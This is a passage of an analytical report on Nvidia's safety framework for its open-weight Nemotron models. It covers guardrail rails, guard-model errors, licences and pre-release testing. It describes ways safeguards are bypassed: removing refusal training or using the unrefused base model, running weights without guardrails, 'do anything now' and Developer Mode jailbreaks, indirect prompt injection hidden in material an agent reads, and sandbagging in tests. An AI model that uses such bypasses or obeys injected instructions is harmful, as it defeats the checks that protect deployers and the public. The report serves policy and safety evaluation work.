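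### Why a model file is not a system

Even if Nvidia rated Nemotron MR5, the Detailed Risk Assessment would cover less than it would for a finished product. Simkin and colleagues regard a model file as "just a piece of software code plus learned parameters", not a system, so Nvidia's controls apply only to the model and its data.

This is reasonable for many of Nvidia's products. Simkin and colleagues describe model files as designed for specific capabilities, such as image classification, translation and anomaly detection. A file that classifies images can do little harm until someone connects it to a camera and uses its output to make decisions. Nemotron is different because the "system" around it needs only a text box, and anyone who runs it with free software can immediately have it write a working cyberattack or a convincing lie.

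The rule removes all three controls that Nvidia's worked example lists against disinformation: a filter for toxic prompts, a limit on how many requests a user can make, and a hidden watermark in the output. According to the template, these act on the input data, the system and the output data. None of them changes the weights, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out.

Using the ratings that best reproduce Nvidia's scores, the controls together reduce the risk from 48 to 5. Without them, it climbs back:

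- with no limit on requests, 1 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 7.5
- with no prompt filter either, 4 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 30
- with no watermark either, 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48

For the model file alone, the residual risk score is the same as the initial score. Nvidia's example may well describe a model running on the company's own servers, where the controls would work, but the company has not published a similar example for a downloaded model.

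Some controls are built into the released model file. Nvidia filters its training data to remove material that would make misuse more likely, and it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. For Ultra, it took about 45,000 safety examples from an earlier model and machine-translated them into six languages. It then translated each translation back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much, which removed 10% to 15% per language. After balancing the languages, it had about 135,000 examples.

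However, Nvidia also publishes the base model, which has not had that training. Anyone who wants a Nemotron without the refusals can download the base model instead of removing them. It is less convenient to use, and Nvidia has good reasons to publish it, since researchers and companies prefer to start from it when training their own versions. But a risk assessment of the release ought to score the least protected file in it, and the framework does not say which file staff should assess.

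Nvidia's newer work helps the companies that have to build the missing layer. The guidance it wrote with Microsoft covers controls as well as tests (Scovetta, 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*). With Model Risk Bench, a company can choose a model, find its weaknesses, train it to do better and test it again, according to the Chinese technology news report *助力AI管控* (IT之家, 2026). Cisco contributed tools for checking code, personal data and an agent's use of other software, and the research company Goodfire is working with Nvidia on detecting harmful intent from a model's internal activity. All this will help a careful bank, but it does nothing to stop a downloader who wants the model to be dangerous.

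### What the model cards record

The model card is the only public record the framework promises, and Simkin and colleagues write that "all relevant data from the risk evaluation process" goes into it. A reader could reasonably expect it to list the hazards, the initial and residual scores for each, and the controls that account for the difference.

Nemotron's model cards resemble product descriptions with some safety information attached. Nvidia's page for 3.5 Lightning gives the model's licence, six supported languages, number format and instructions for running it. The cards also report benchmark scores, and Nvidia's usual format adds short subcards on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. This information is useful to developers and is more than some companies provide. But no Nemotron card is known to include an MR level, a scored hazard or the name of whoever approved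 the release.

Simkin and colleagues also sensibly suggest rough tests during development, at 50% confidence, and much more thorough ones for the card, at 95% to 99%. The published scores do not seem to reflect this. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* averages repeated runs, gives most scores to two decimal places without a margin of error, and warns that its scores may differ from those on the cards. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, the full-precision model scored 50.0% and the compressed version 55.7%. Compression normally makes a model slightly worse, so much of that difference is probably chance. If a score on a weapons test varied as much, a reader could not tell whether a new version had become more dangerous.

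Many of the scores also do not measure risk. The main comparison of those two versions includes more than thirty tests of how useful the model is, from coding to reading charts, but none of whether it could help with a weapon. Scale AI found that several risks in the Nvidia and Microsoft guidance had no public test, and built its own tests in time for December 2026.

A card also describes only the files it came with. Unsloth, a company that adapts open models for ordinary computers, has published its own copies of Bolt. Its *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* keeps Nvidia's licence, links to Nvidia's datasets, and includes a version compressed to less than two bits per parameter. It would be unreasonable to expect Nvidia to assess every such copy, but heavy compression can change how a model behaves, including when it refuses, and a user who finds the model through Unsloth may never see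 Nvidia's card.

Nvidia could fix the most important omission by adding one line to each model card that gives the MR level, the score on each of the three rows, and the wording that led to it. Readers could then see whether Nvidia considers Nemotron a text generator or a model with undefined capabilities, and whether a committee had to approve it.

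## Guardrail software and what remains of it after download

Nvidia's engineering teams choose their own controls, but Simkin and colleagues describe one option, NeMo Guardrails, in far more detail than the rest. It is free, open-source software that a company places around a language model to check the model's inputs, its outputs and what it does in between. The software can protect a company that runs Nemotron from hostile or careless users, but it does nothing against someone who downloads Nemotron to misuse it, because that person decides whether to install the guardrails.

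### One request through the five rails

NeMo Guardrails has five kinds of check, which Nvidia calls rails. Suppose a bank downloads a Nemotron model and builds a customer-service assistant around it. A customer types in her account number and asks why a bookshop charged her twice.

The input rail runs before the model receives the message. It can reject the message, which ends the process, or change it and pass it on. Here it replaces the account number with a placeholder. NVIDIA's *Rails Overview* lists the common uses of input rails as content safety, jailbreak detection, topic control and masking personal data. The bank would therefore also use the input rail to try to stop a customer who asked about explosives.

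The dialog rail reduces each message to a short label called its "canonical form". Customers can ask about a payment in hundreds of ways, but the software gives them all the same label, such as "ask about a charge". The label determines whether the assistant runs an action, lets the model write the next step, or sends a reply that the bank wrote in advance. If a customer asked which shares to buy, the bank would probably prefer the prepared reply for legal reasons.

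Many assistants also search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieval rail checks each passage before the model receives it. It can discard or edit the passage, for instance by masking another customer's name in an old complaint about the same bookshop.

The model has to call the bank's other software to look up or refund the payment. Execution rails check these tool calls. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, they cover the call itself, its arguments and its result. The bank could use them to allow refunds only to the customer's own account and only up to a set amount.

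The output rail receives the model's draft answer and can block or edit it before the customer sees it. It might remove personal data or compare the answer with the bank's documents to catch an invented fee.

Each rail has its own trigger in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*. Retrieval rails run only after a search, and execution rails run only before or after an action. A simple question may therefore pass through only the first and last checks.

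The bank gets only the rails it configures. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* explains that if none are configured, the software essentially forwards every request to the model. Input and output rails, the most common types, are enough for a chatbot that only talks, but the execution rail is probably the most important of the five for an agent that can move money.

Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a version of the software that companies can run as a service. One endpoint passes a user's message through the input rails, the model and the output rails. Another checks a message without calling the model, and developers can also send it retrieved documents or tool calls. The second endpoint is flexible and lets a team test its rails cheaply, but developers have to write the code that submits each tool call for checking.

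### Guard models and their errors

Some rails need only simple rules, such as a pattern that matches account numbers. For rails that depend on what a text means, developers often use a guard model, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

The components Simkin and colleagues list come from several companies. Nvidia's Ardennes detects jailbreaks, and Microsoft's Presidio finds personal data. AlignScore checks facts, while Patronus Lynx and CleanLab look for statements the model has made up. Developers can use Meta's Llama Guard or Nvidia's Aegis for content safety.

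Aegis is a version of Llama Guard that Nvidia trained further on its own Aegis Content Safety Dataset. It has two variants: Defensive, which classifies borderline text as unsafe, and Permissive, which classifies it as safe. A children's homework helper should probably use Defensive, but a crime novelist would find that variant too restrictive.

The main Aegis categories are the usual concerns of content moderation, such as violence, illegal weapons, drugs, self-harm and harassment. These overlap only partly with the four frontier hazards in Nvidia's framework, so a guard model could do well on its own categories and still be a poor defence against the worst misuse. A question about growing a dangerous microbe, for example, may look like biology homework and lack the obvious warning signs of a threat against a neighbour.

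Simkin and colleagues do not report how many dangerous messages any of these components catches, how many harmless ones it blocks, or how much delay it adds. A company needs all three figures to decide whether a guard is worth using, and the number of harmless messages blocked is easy to underestimate.

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are dangerous. It has a guard that catches 95% of the dangerous messages and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, and a real guard could be better or worse.)

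- Dangerous messages blocked: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Harmless messages blocked: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

About 95% of the messages the guard blocks are harmless, so the bank would be under pressure to loosen it, even though five dangerous messages a day already get through.

The delay from guardrail checks is minor for a chatbot but can add up for an agent. If each check takes a fifth of a second, and the software checks every tool call before and after it runs, an agent that makes 50 calls spends 20 seconds waiting. This gives developers who want a fast product a reason to turn some guardrails off.

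### How much layers help

Simkin and colleagues recommend placing safeguards at several points, so that "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". This is good advice and standard practice in computer security, but it helps less if the layers fail in the same ways.

Suppose an input guard and an output guard each miss 10% of dangerous exchanges. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same exchange only 1% of the time. If the bank uses the same guard model for both, a subject that the model handles badly in the input may also get past it in the output, and the combined miss rate could be much closer to 10%. False alarms also add up, so two guards that each block 2% of harmless messages will together block up to 4%.

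Nvidia's red team, the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses, tests each guardrail component separately. This helps improve the components, but it can't show how often they fail together. To measure that, Nvidia would also have to attack the complete system and publish how many attempts got past every component.

Safeguards can be removed or evaded. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers still got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7% (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), meaning the safeguards would stop about 93% of individual attempts. The report's figure is for AI safeguards in general and does not measure NeMo Guardrails.

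Two independent layers with a combined miss rate of 1% would do much better. An attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the quality of the guard. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit attempts by suspending an account after the third suspicious message. A person who runs the model at home can make as many attempts as they like, and can also run it without the guardrail.

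### The case for guardrails run by the deployer

Nvidia still has good reasons to put so much effort into software outside the model. Simkin and colleagues emphasise that developers can add safeguards to NeMo Guardrails as new threats emerge. Changing a rail is much quicker than retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Companies that already have a copy of the weights can also update the guardrail without replacing the model.

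The organisation that deploys a model also knows how it will be used, which Nvidia can't know. A poison-control centre needs an assistant that will discuss lethal doses in detail, and a games company almost certainly doesn't. If Nvidia relied only on one set of refusals trained into the weights, they would be too strict for the poison-control centre or too lax for the games company. The guardrail software is open source, so either organisation can inspect and test it before trusting it.

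The disadvantage is that somebody has to do this work. Nvidia can publish a better jailbreak detector, but it can't make the bank install it. On a defence network with no outside connection, like the one in Scale AI's example, a person would have to carry the update in.

Guardrails can still work after download if whoever runs the model wants them to. The bank has its own copy of Nemotron and wants its guardrails to work, so they can still block a customer's dangerous request or a document that contains hidden instructions. METR warns that deployment mitigations are effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure, which is true when the person running the model wants to misuse it but too sweeping as a general rule.

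Guardrails on downloaded models are therefore reasonable protection against accidents and against attacks on honest companies. Of the four frontier hazards, they are best suited to preventing discrimination, since most employers do not want to break the law. They are poor protection against weapons and cyberattacks, where the main worry is someone who would run the model without them.

### Which controls survive a download

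Nvidia's framework has many other controls, and most of them need a server that Nvidia operates. The table sorts the main ones by how the company releases the model.

| Control | Model on Nvidia's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Works | Works, unless someone trains the model on the missing material |
| NeMo Guardrails | Nvidia can require it | Works if the person running the model installs it |
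| API keys and customer identity checks | Work | No effect |
| Request caps and time-based quotas | Work | Only if a deployer sets its own |
| Monitoring and blocking of misuse | Work | Only on a deployer's own service, and Nvidia sees nothing |
| Limits on tools and autonomy | Nvidia can impose them | The person running the model decides |
| Human approval of important decisions | Nvidia can require it for actions it controls | The person running the model decides |
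| Limits on fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer | Work within that service | No effect on people who use other software |
| Gradual expansion of access | Works | Works only until publication |
| Return to an earlier version | Works | Affects only later downloads |
| Market removal or deletion | Works | Affects only copies that Nvidia controls |
| Security bulletins and incident plans | Work | Help deployers who read the warnings and act on them |

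Of the controls in the table, only the first stays in place by default after download. The others either disappear or depend on somebody outside Nvidia. Refusal training, which is not in the table, also remains in the finished model, but the base model that Nvidia publishes alongside it has none.

Simkin and colleagues concede that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" when a model is available for download. They add that a model does not always carry more residual risk than a complete system, and that staff should consider the types of hazard and how risk might spread. The claim about residual risk is fair for a component like a road-sign detector, which can do nothing on its own, but much less convincing for a general language model.

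Nvidia also applies its strictest rules to hosted models, where the stakes may be lowest. It designed its web services for people who want to try a model before building it into a product. If a customer then moves to a private copy for the product itself, Nvidia's controls end just as the model starts to serve customers and handle money.

Nvidia could get more out of its existing controls. Simkin and colleagues suggest that a company can restrict access to a small audience at first and expand it as it learns about the risks. This approach suits open models well. Nvidia could run each new Nemotron on its own servers for a few months, study how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. The wait would be a real drawback for developers, since a model can look old after half a year, but Nvidia cannot reverse its decision once the weights are published.

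An easier improvement would be for Nvidia to ship its language-model containers with basic input, output and execution rails on by default. A malicious user would turn them off, but a busy developer at an honest company might well keep them.

### Restricting tools while promoting agents

One control in Nvidia's framework conflicts with the purpose of Nemotron. To make hazards more predictable, Simkin and colleagues recommend restricting "advanced autonomy functions", such as a model's ability to give itself new sub-goals or carry out long tasks. They also recommend restricting tool use, such as function calls and web browsing, and say that preventing high levels of autonomy can dramatically reduce the systemic risks of frontier models.

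Nvidia promotes Nemotron for almost exactly these abilities. It trains and tests the models for long-running agent tasks, and it releases the training environments for free so other developers can do the same.

The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the advice is for models with serious risks and Nvidia may believe that Nemotron's risks are modest. A company can also give a capable agent very few tools.

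Nvidia makes the model more autonomous during training, when it has full control, but leaves thousands of people it doesn't know to restrict that autonomy. If Nvidia thought autonomy was a serious hazard in a particular release, the most reliable remedy would be to train the model less thoroughly for long tasks. That would make Nemotron less useful and less competitive, and there is no sign that Nvidia has done it.

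Execution rails are a sensible compromise for honest companies because they let an agent use tools but check how it uses them. They need careful design. Suppose the bank allows refunds of up to $60, and a confused agent makes a hundred refunds of $50. A rail that checks each call separately would approve them all, and the bank would lose $5,000. The bank also needs a running total, a limit on the number of refunds, and a person who is alerted when something looks odd.

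Simkin and colleagues also recommend a human in the loop for all decisions in high-stakes contexts. This is a stronger safeguard than an automated rail, as long as the person has time to think. An employee who has to approve four hundred refunds in a morning will probably start approving them without reading them.

### What a licence can do

Nvidia can also use its licences to control what people do with a model. Simkin and colleagues list licence agreements among the measures that make hazards more predictable, because a licence can explicitly forbid certain applications.

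Licence terms differ between Nemotron releases. The models that Nvidia built from Llama also carried Meta's licence, whose acceptable-use rules forbid weapons development. In 2025, users automatically lost their rights under Nvidia's own Open Model License if they disabled or weakened a safety guardrail contained in the model without substituting a similar one that suited their use.

The exception for substitutes is sensible, since it lets a hospital replace a filter that blocks ordinary medical questions. But the clause covers less than it first appears to. NeMo Guardrails is a separate program, so a company that never installs it has not disabled anything in the model. Someone who downloads the base model hasn't removed its refusals either, because it never had any. It is also debatable whether a trained tendency to refuse counts as a guardrail.

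Enforcement would be harder still, because Nvidia would have to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and bring a case in a country whose courts would hear it. Nvidia has little chance of discovering what people do with the model on their own computers. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, Nvidia could have to rely on a contract, and people who get the model from a third party may never have agreed to Nvidia's terms.

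These terms could still influence established companies. A firm that sells a public product based on Nemotron has lawyers, customers and a reputation, and losing the licence could force it to rebuild the product around another model. But the users most likely to comply with the terms, like those most likely to keep the guardrails, are the ones Nvidia is least worried about.

### How SaferAI scored the safeguards

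SaferAI's reviewers divided safeguards into three groups. Containment means keeping the weights from thieves, deployment measures prevent misuse of a model in service, and assurance processes are meant to prevent loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia these scores:

| Safeguards | Nvidia | Median of the twelve companies | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 30% | 28% | 74% (Amazon) |
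| Deployment | 19% | 25% | 40% (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) |
| Assurance | 7% | 6% | 30% (OpenAI) |

Nvidia did best on containment, which matters least for a company that intends to publish its model weights. Securing the weights can prevent theft before release and would be essential if Nvidia decided not to release a model, but once they are published there is nothing left to steal. Containment still accounts for more than half of Nvidia's combined score of 19% for the three groups. The reviewers weighted the groups at 35%, 35% and 30%, so their contributions are 10.5, 6.7 and 2.1 percentage points.

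The containment score also depends partly on the phrases that are missing from the framework dated August 2025, such as "extreme isolation of weight storage". Stelling and colleagues cite these phrases to explain why they gave Nvidia 50% for defining its measures.

The reviewers may have used an older version, but a mistake now looks more likely. They support their scores with longer passages and page numbers. The passages on safeguards match the August text, and the disputed phrases appear only in the reviewers' comments. In its March 2025 edition, METR also quotes Nvidia's commitment on access to weights from page 12 of the framework. The wording matches the August version and does not mention extreme isolation, though that phrase could have appeared elsewhere in the older document.

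The error, if it is one, has little effect on Nvidia's overall score for the framework. If the reviewers lowered the 50% to 25%, the containment score would fall from 30% to 15%, but the overall score would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Nvidia scored 25% for defining its deployment measures and 10% for showing that they are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues find the framework reasonably precise because it names particular tools and explains what each of the five rails does, but they object that it does not connect these tools to any standard they must meet. The 10% is for the argument about layers, which the reviewers rightly regard as minimal evidence. Nvidia scored zero for outside verification because it has no process for outsiders to verify its safeguards.

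Nvidia also received credit, under both containment and deployment, for customer checks and request caps, which work only on a hosted service. A score for Nemotron as a downloaded model would have to exclude them and would presumably be lower.

The 7% for assurance comes from two small credits, one for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that researchers can also use to test whether a model has unlearned that knowledge, and one for the advice to restrict autonomy and tool use. The reviewers found no credible plan to develop further measures, such as a way to deal with a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most companies scored badly here, and Nvidia is slightly above the median. But most of them keep their best models on their own servers, where they can at least switch off an agent that misbehaves. Nvidia can't switch off a Nemotron agent running on someone else's computer.

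## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

Nvidia cannot recall a Nemotron model once it has been downloaded, so it needs to find any dangerous capabilities before it publishes the weights. Simkin and colleagues describe three ways to look for them: an automated scanner called garak, public benchmarks, and red-teaming by human experts. These mostly show whether a model will produce things it shouldn't, and give much less evidence of what it could do for someone who has removed its refusals, which matters more for open weights.

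### How garak works

Garak is free software that sends a language model large numbers of hostile prompts and checks the replies for signs of failure. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare it to Nmap, a program that security staff use to scan computer networks. Leon Derczynski also wrote Nvidia's framework with three others.

The model under test, called the generator, can be a file on the tester's computer, an online service or a complete chatbot. A probe is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, and a detector examines the replies. Testers can also add "buffs", which alter the prompts, such as by paraphrasing or encoding them, to see whether a disguised request succeeds where a plain one failed.

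One probe checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and upload malware under it, which the next programmer who follows the model's advice will install. The detector looks up each recommended package in a public index and records a failure if it isn't there.

At its launch in 2024, garak also had probes for malware generation, jailbreaks that tell the model it can "do anything now", training data leaks, and ethnic slurs. Most use a fixed list of prompts. A few adapt to the target's replies. In one of these, a second, smaller model chats with the target and tries to steer it into toxic language.

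After each run, garak produces a log of every prompt, reply and detector result, a separate log of the failures, and a summary page that lists the most successful probes first. The log of failures is probably the most useful for engineers, because they can read what went wrong.

### What a pass rate means

A pass rate is the share of replies in which the detector found no failure. If a probe gets 1,000 replies and the detector flags 30, the pass rate is 97%. The pass rate is a good way to compare two versions of a model under the same settings. If it drops to 80% after an update, the update has probably weakened the model's defences.

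An attacker's chance of success can be higher than 3%, because attackers choose their prompts and can keep using any trick that works.

The rate also depends on the detector. Some detectors search for phrases like "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". They can miss harmful instructions that contain no such phrase and flag a polite refusal to enter Developer Mode. Garak uses trained classifiers for some other failures, but Derczynski and colleagues warn that measuring the detectors' performance is difficult and may require labelling replies by hand for each model.

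The garak paper also acknowledges that no scanner can cover every weakness and that the launch version had probes only in English. Garak does not test the system around the model, such as its access controls or its ability to run code, which is a serious gap for agents. The paper calls it "pointless" to treat the results as a benchmark, since testers choose different probes for different purposes. Even grouping the same results under different headings changes the top-level scores. A garak score on a model card would therefore mean little unless the card also gave the version, probes and settings used.

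Simkin and colleagues nonetheless call garak a "highest-priority assessment of models before release", though they set no pass rate. Prioritizing it is sensible because a scan is quick and repeatable and can catch embarrassing mistakes early, but it would be a poor basis for the final decision to publish a model.

Derczynski and colleagues' adaptive probe drew toxic replies from GPT-2 17.0% of the time and from GPT-4 2.9% of the time. By this measure, GPT-2, a far less capable model from 2019, looks about six times worse than GPT-4. That may be a fair comparison of how easily the two models produce insults, but GPT-4 could give a criminal far more help.

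### The benchmarks Nvidia names

Simkin and colleagues name ten public benchmarks. The table compares each with the four frontier hazards in Nvidia's framework: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and discrimination.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Closest frontier hazard | Adaptation Nvidia suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common misconceptions | Manipulation, loosely | None |
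| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | Manipulation, loosely | None |
| GLUE | Ordinary language skills, such as recognising a paraphrase | None | None |
| BBQ | Reliance on stereotypes when answering questions | Discrimination | None |
| BOLD | Bias in open-ended writing about different groups | Discrimination | None |
| WMDP | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks | Weapons and cyber offence | None |
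| MBPP | Writing short Python programs | Cyber offence, if adapted | Test for malicious code |
| MoleculeNet | Predicting the properties of molecules | Chemical weapons, if adapted | Test whether the model can generate toxic compounds |
| ARC | Answering school science questions | None | Test for unintended abilities |
| AILuminate | Whether replies to hazardous prompts are acceptable | Several, mainly through refusals | None |

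BBQ and BOLD directly measure discrimination at scale, which Nvidia counts as a frontier hazard. WMDP is the only test on the list that measures dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks without adaptation. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that few public benchmarks directly target frontier risks.

Tests of truthfulness are a poor way to measure a model's capacity for manipulation. A propagandist needs a model that writes convincing lies on request, and a model that knows the facts well may be better at this. Simkin and colleagues list GLUE among tests of a model's tendency to produce false or misleading content, which is an even stranger choice because GLUE is a collection of language exercises.

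The suggested adaptations would also take a lot of work. MBPP consists of small programming problems, so testing for malicious code would mean writing new problems and deciding what counts as a dangerous answer. MoleculeNet tests whether a model can predict the properties of known molecules, which is a different task from inventing a poisonous one. Simkin and colleagues do not say whether Nvidia has made any of these changes.

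AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Simkin and colleagues describe it as a broad assessment that includes fairness and explainability, but version 1.0 grades a chatbot's replies to hazardous prompts in twelve categories. A capable model can therefore do well by declining to answer.

### Refusing and being unable

Suppose one model could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses 99% of such requests, while a second always tries to answer but gives useless instructions. A refusal test would rank the first model as much safer. That ranking might be right if both models ran on Nvidia's servers, where staff could suspend anyone who kept asking. If Nvidia released both models' weights, the first would be far more dangerous, because anyone with the weights could train it to stop refusing.

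Nvidia's safety training mostly affects what a model will say. For example, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes treating each sensitive request as a classification problem. Nvidia trains the model to pick the type of response that fits its safety guidelines, and a content-moderation classifier then removes unsafe examples. This should make the model a better assistant for ordinary users, but it probably retains whatever it learned about chemistry earlier in training.

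The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to how leading developers test their models, recommends keeping "low-refusal models" for testing because ordinary safety training can hide abilities that even people with few resources could recover through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. The guide also advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, since the model may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging).

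Testers would do better to start with the finished Nemotron model than with the base model. They would then remove its refusals, train it further on the dangerous subject, and give it the tools an attacker would have. Testing the base model would avoid most refusals, but that model lacks the later training that makes Nemotron good at using tools and completing long tasks.

Other developers have shown that this is practical. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger model to maximise its capabilities in biology and cyber offence, and concluded that even the fine-tuned version fell short of the company's "High" level. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic included "helpful-only" versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests for biological risks, even though it does not publish the model's weights.

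### What a fuller assessment involves

The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods, which differ in cost and in how much they can prove.

The option that takes the fewest resources is a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one that somebody has already tested. Nvidia has much of what it needs for this. The Forum lists the GPQA science questions and the SWE-bench software tests among the useful indicators, and Nvidia publishes Nemotron's scores on both. Nvidia would still need to add tests that relate more directly to the hazards and choose a reference model.

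A new model can pass such an assessment in two ways. It can be weaker than a model that was safe without safeguards, or it can be about as capable as a model that was safe because of its safeguards, provided the developer gives the new model similar safeguards. Only the first way works for a downloadable model, because the developer can't filter requests or ban accounts when people run the model themselves.

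A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can provide a particular skill that experts think an attacker lacks. For example, if novices usually fail to make a biological weapon because they cannot carry out the laboratory work, testers check whether the model can guide them through it. The assessment can miss a danger if the experts choose the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker combines two models, using one for ideas and the other for practical details.

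The most realistic method is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a safe version of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without. Testers then compare how often each group succeeds. This comes closest to measuring how much harm the model would add, but it takes time, expert supervision and enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance.

Amazon has published an example that combines several kinds of test. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, assessed a model that Amazon offers only as a hosted service. They looked for help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. These were the results for biology and chemistry:

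| Test | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple-choice knowledge | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Multiple-choice knowledge | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the right correction for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding and correcting such faults in open-ended answers | 10% | 23% |

The WMDP scores barely changed, while the BioLP-Bench score more than doubled. A developer that used only WMDP, the one weapons benchmark Nvidia names, would have missed most of the improvement in practical laboratory skills.

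An outside company, Nemesys Insights, then tested the model with 120 biology prompts of its own choosing, leaving out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored each answer blind. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

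The cyber tests are less convincing because Amazon left the model's safeguards on. In one hacking exercise, the model planned an attack correctly, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. Krishna and colleagues attribute several other failures to safety training rather than a lack of technical knowledge. These results may be reassuring for a hosted model, but they would be worrying for an open one, since an attacker could remove both the filter and the safety training.

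METR reviewed the AI research tests and found that the model's solutions to six engineering tasks either did not work or were much worse than the reference solutions. It agreed that the model was below Amazon's threshold, but noticed that filters had been active in another set of trials and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. Nvidia would need to run its tests with safeguards off from the start.

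*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a much larger study, with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the overall weapons threshold, but it improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. If Nvidia found the same problem in a downloadable Nemotron, it would have to retrain the model, withhold it or accept the risk.

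### Safety results for Nemotron

Nvidia's published safety checks on Nemotron go back at least to Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. Its model card listed a content-safety test using Aegis, human red-teaming, and the vulnerability scanner garak. All three mainly examine how a model responds to harmful or adversarial prompts.

The results below are for models from 2026. Scale AI works with Nvidia to make the models safer, so its tests are not fully independent.

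| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Scale AI | Dangerous prompts, scored by FORTRESS (lower is better) | 25.8 with reasoning, 56.4 without |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Scale AI | Refusal of harmless lookalike prompts | 8% with reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Nvidia | Avoiding wrong guesses about facts, in AA-Omniscience | 68.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | *EvoSafeHarness* | Direct attacks on an agent | 70.5% succeeded |
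| Nemotron 3 Ultra | *EvoSafeHarness* | Indirect attacks on an agent | 48.6% succeeded |

The Scale AI figures predate the additional safety training. The AA-Omniscience result, from *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, measures truthfulness. The other 14 scores in the same comparison also measure ordinary skills and knowledge, such as coding, using tools and reading long documents.

The most worrying results are in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a study of software that protects AI agents. The study tested Nemotron 3 Ultra with direct and indirect attacks on tasks involving computer files, finance and telecoms. In a direct attack, the malicious request typically comes from the user. In an indirect attack, it is hidden in material that the agent reads. With no added protection, 74 of 105 direct attacks (70.5%) and 51 of 105 indirect attacks (48.6%) succeeded. Ultra was one of the most vulnerable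 models in the study, along with Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model against which 71.4% of direct attacks succeeded.

Far fewer attacks succeeded when the agent ran with protective software. With the best setup the researchers found for each of the three areas, only three direct attacks and nine indirect ones succeeded. The agent also completed slightly more of its harmless tasks, 90.0% compared with 87.8%. The software may not do as well against new kinds of attack, because the researchers tuned it on tasks similar to those in the test. Even so, the results give honest companies a strong reason not to run Ultra as an agent without protection.

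None of the results in the table shows how much a Nemotron model could help with a weapon after someone has removed its refusals, how well it could find and exploit flaws in real software, or whether it could automate AI research. The agent attack results reflect a mixture of the model's willingness and ability. Nvidia may have tested for these dangers separately, in which case the model cards would be the obvious place to report the results.

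Other developers vary widely in how much testing they disclose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, and includes outside tests by the security companies Gray Swan and Irregular. The Future of Life Institute compared eight other developers and found detailed tests of weapons, cyber and AI research risks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found no disclosed tests of cyber offence or AI research for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta mentioned weapons tests for Llama 4 but gave no details of the method. Poor disclosure is therefore common among developers known for open models, even though they have the most reason to test before release.

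### How SaferAI scored the testing

Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia very low scores for its commitments on testing:

| Criterion | Nvidia | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that testers try as hard as attackers would | 0% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Setting how often to test | 0% | 100% (Anthropic) |
| Allowing for improvements after training | 10% | 50% (Anthropic and Microsoft) |
| Outside review of test methods | 0% | 25% (G42 and Magic) |
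| Outside replication of tests | 0% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Open-ended red-teaming for unknown risks | 7% | 10% (Amazon) |

Nvidia scored zero on the first row, elicitation, as did four other companies. The reviewers found nothing in Nvidia's framework about fine-tuning models for tests, how much computation testers should use, or what an attacker with the weights could do. The last omission is especially hard to excuse because Nvidia publishes the weights.

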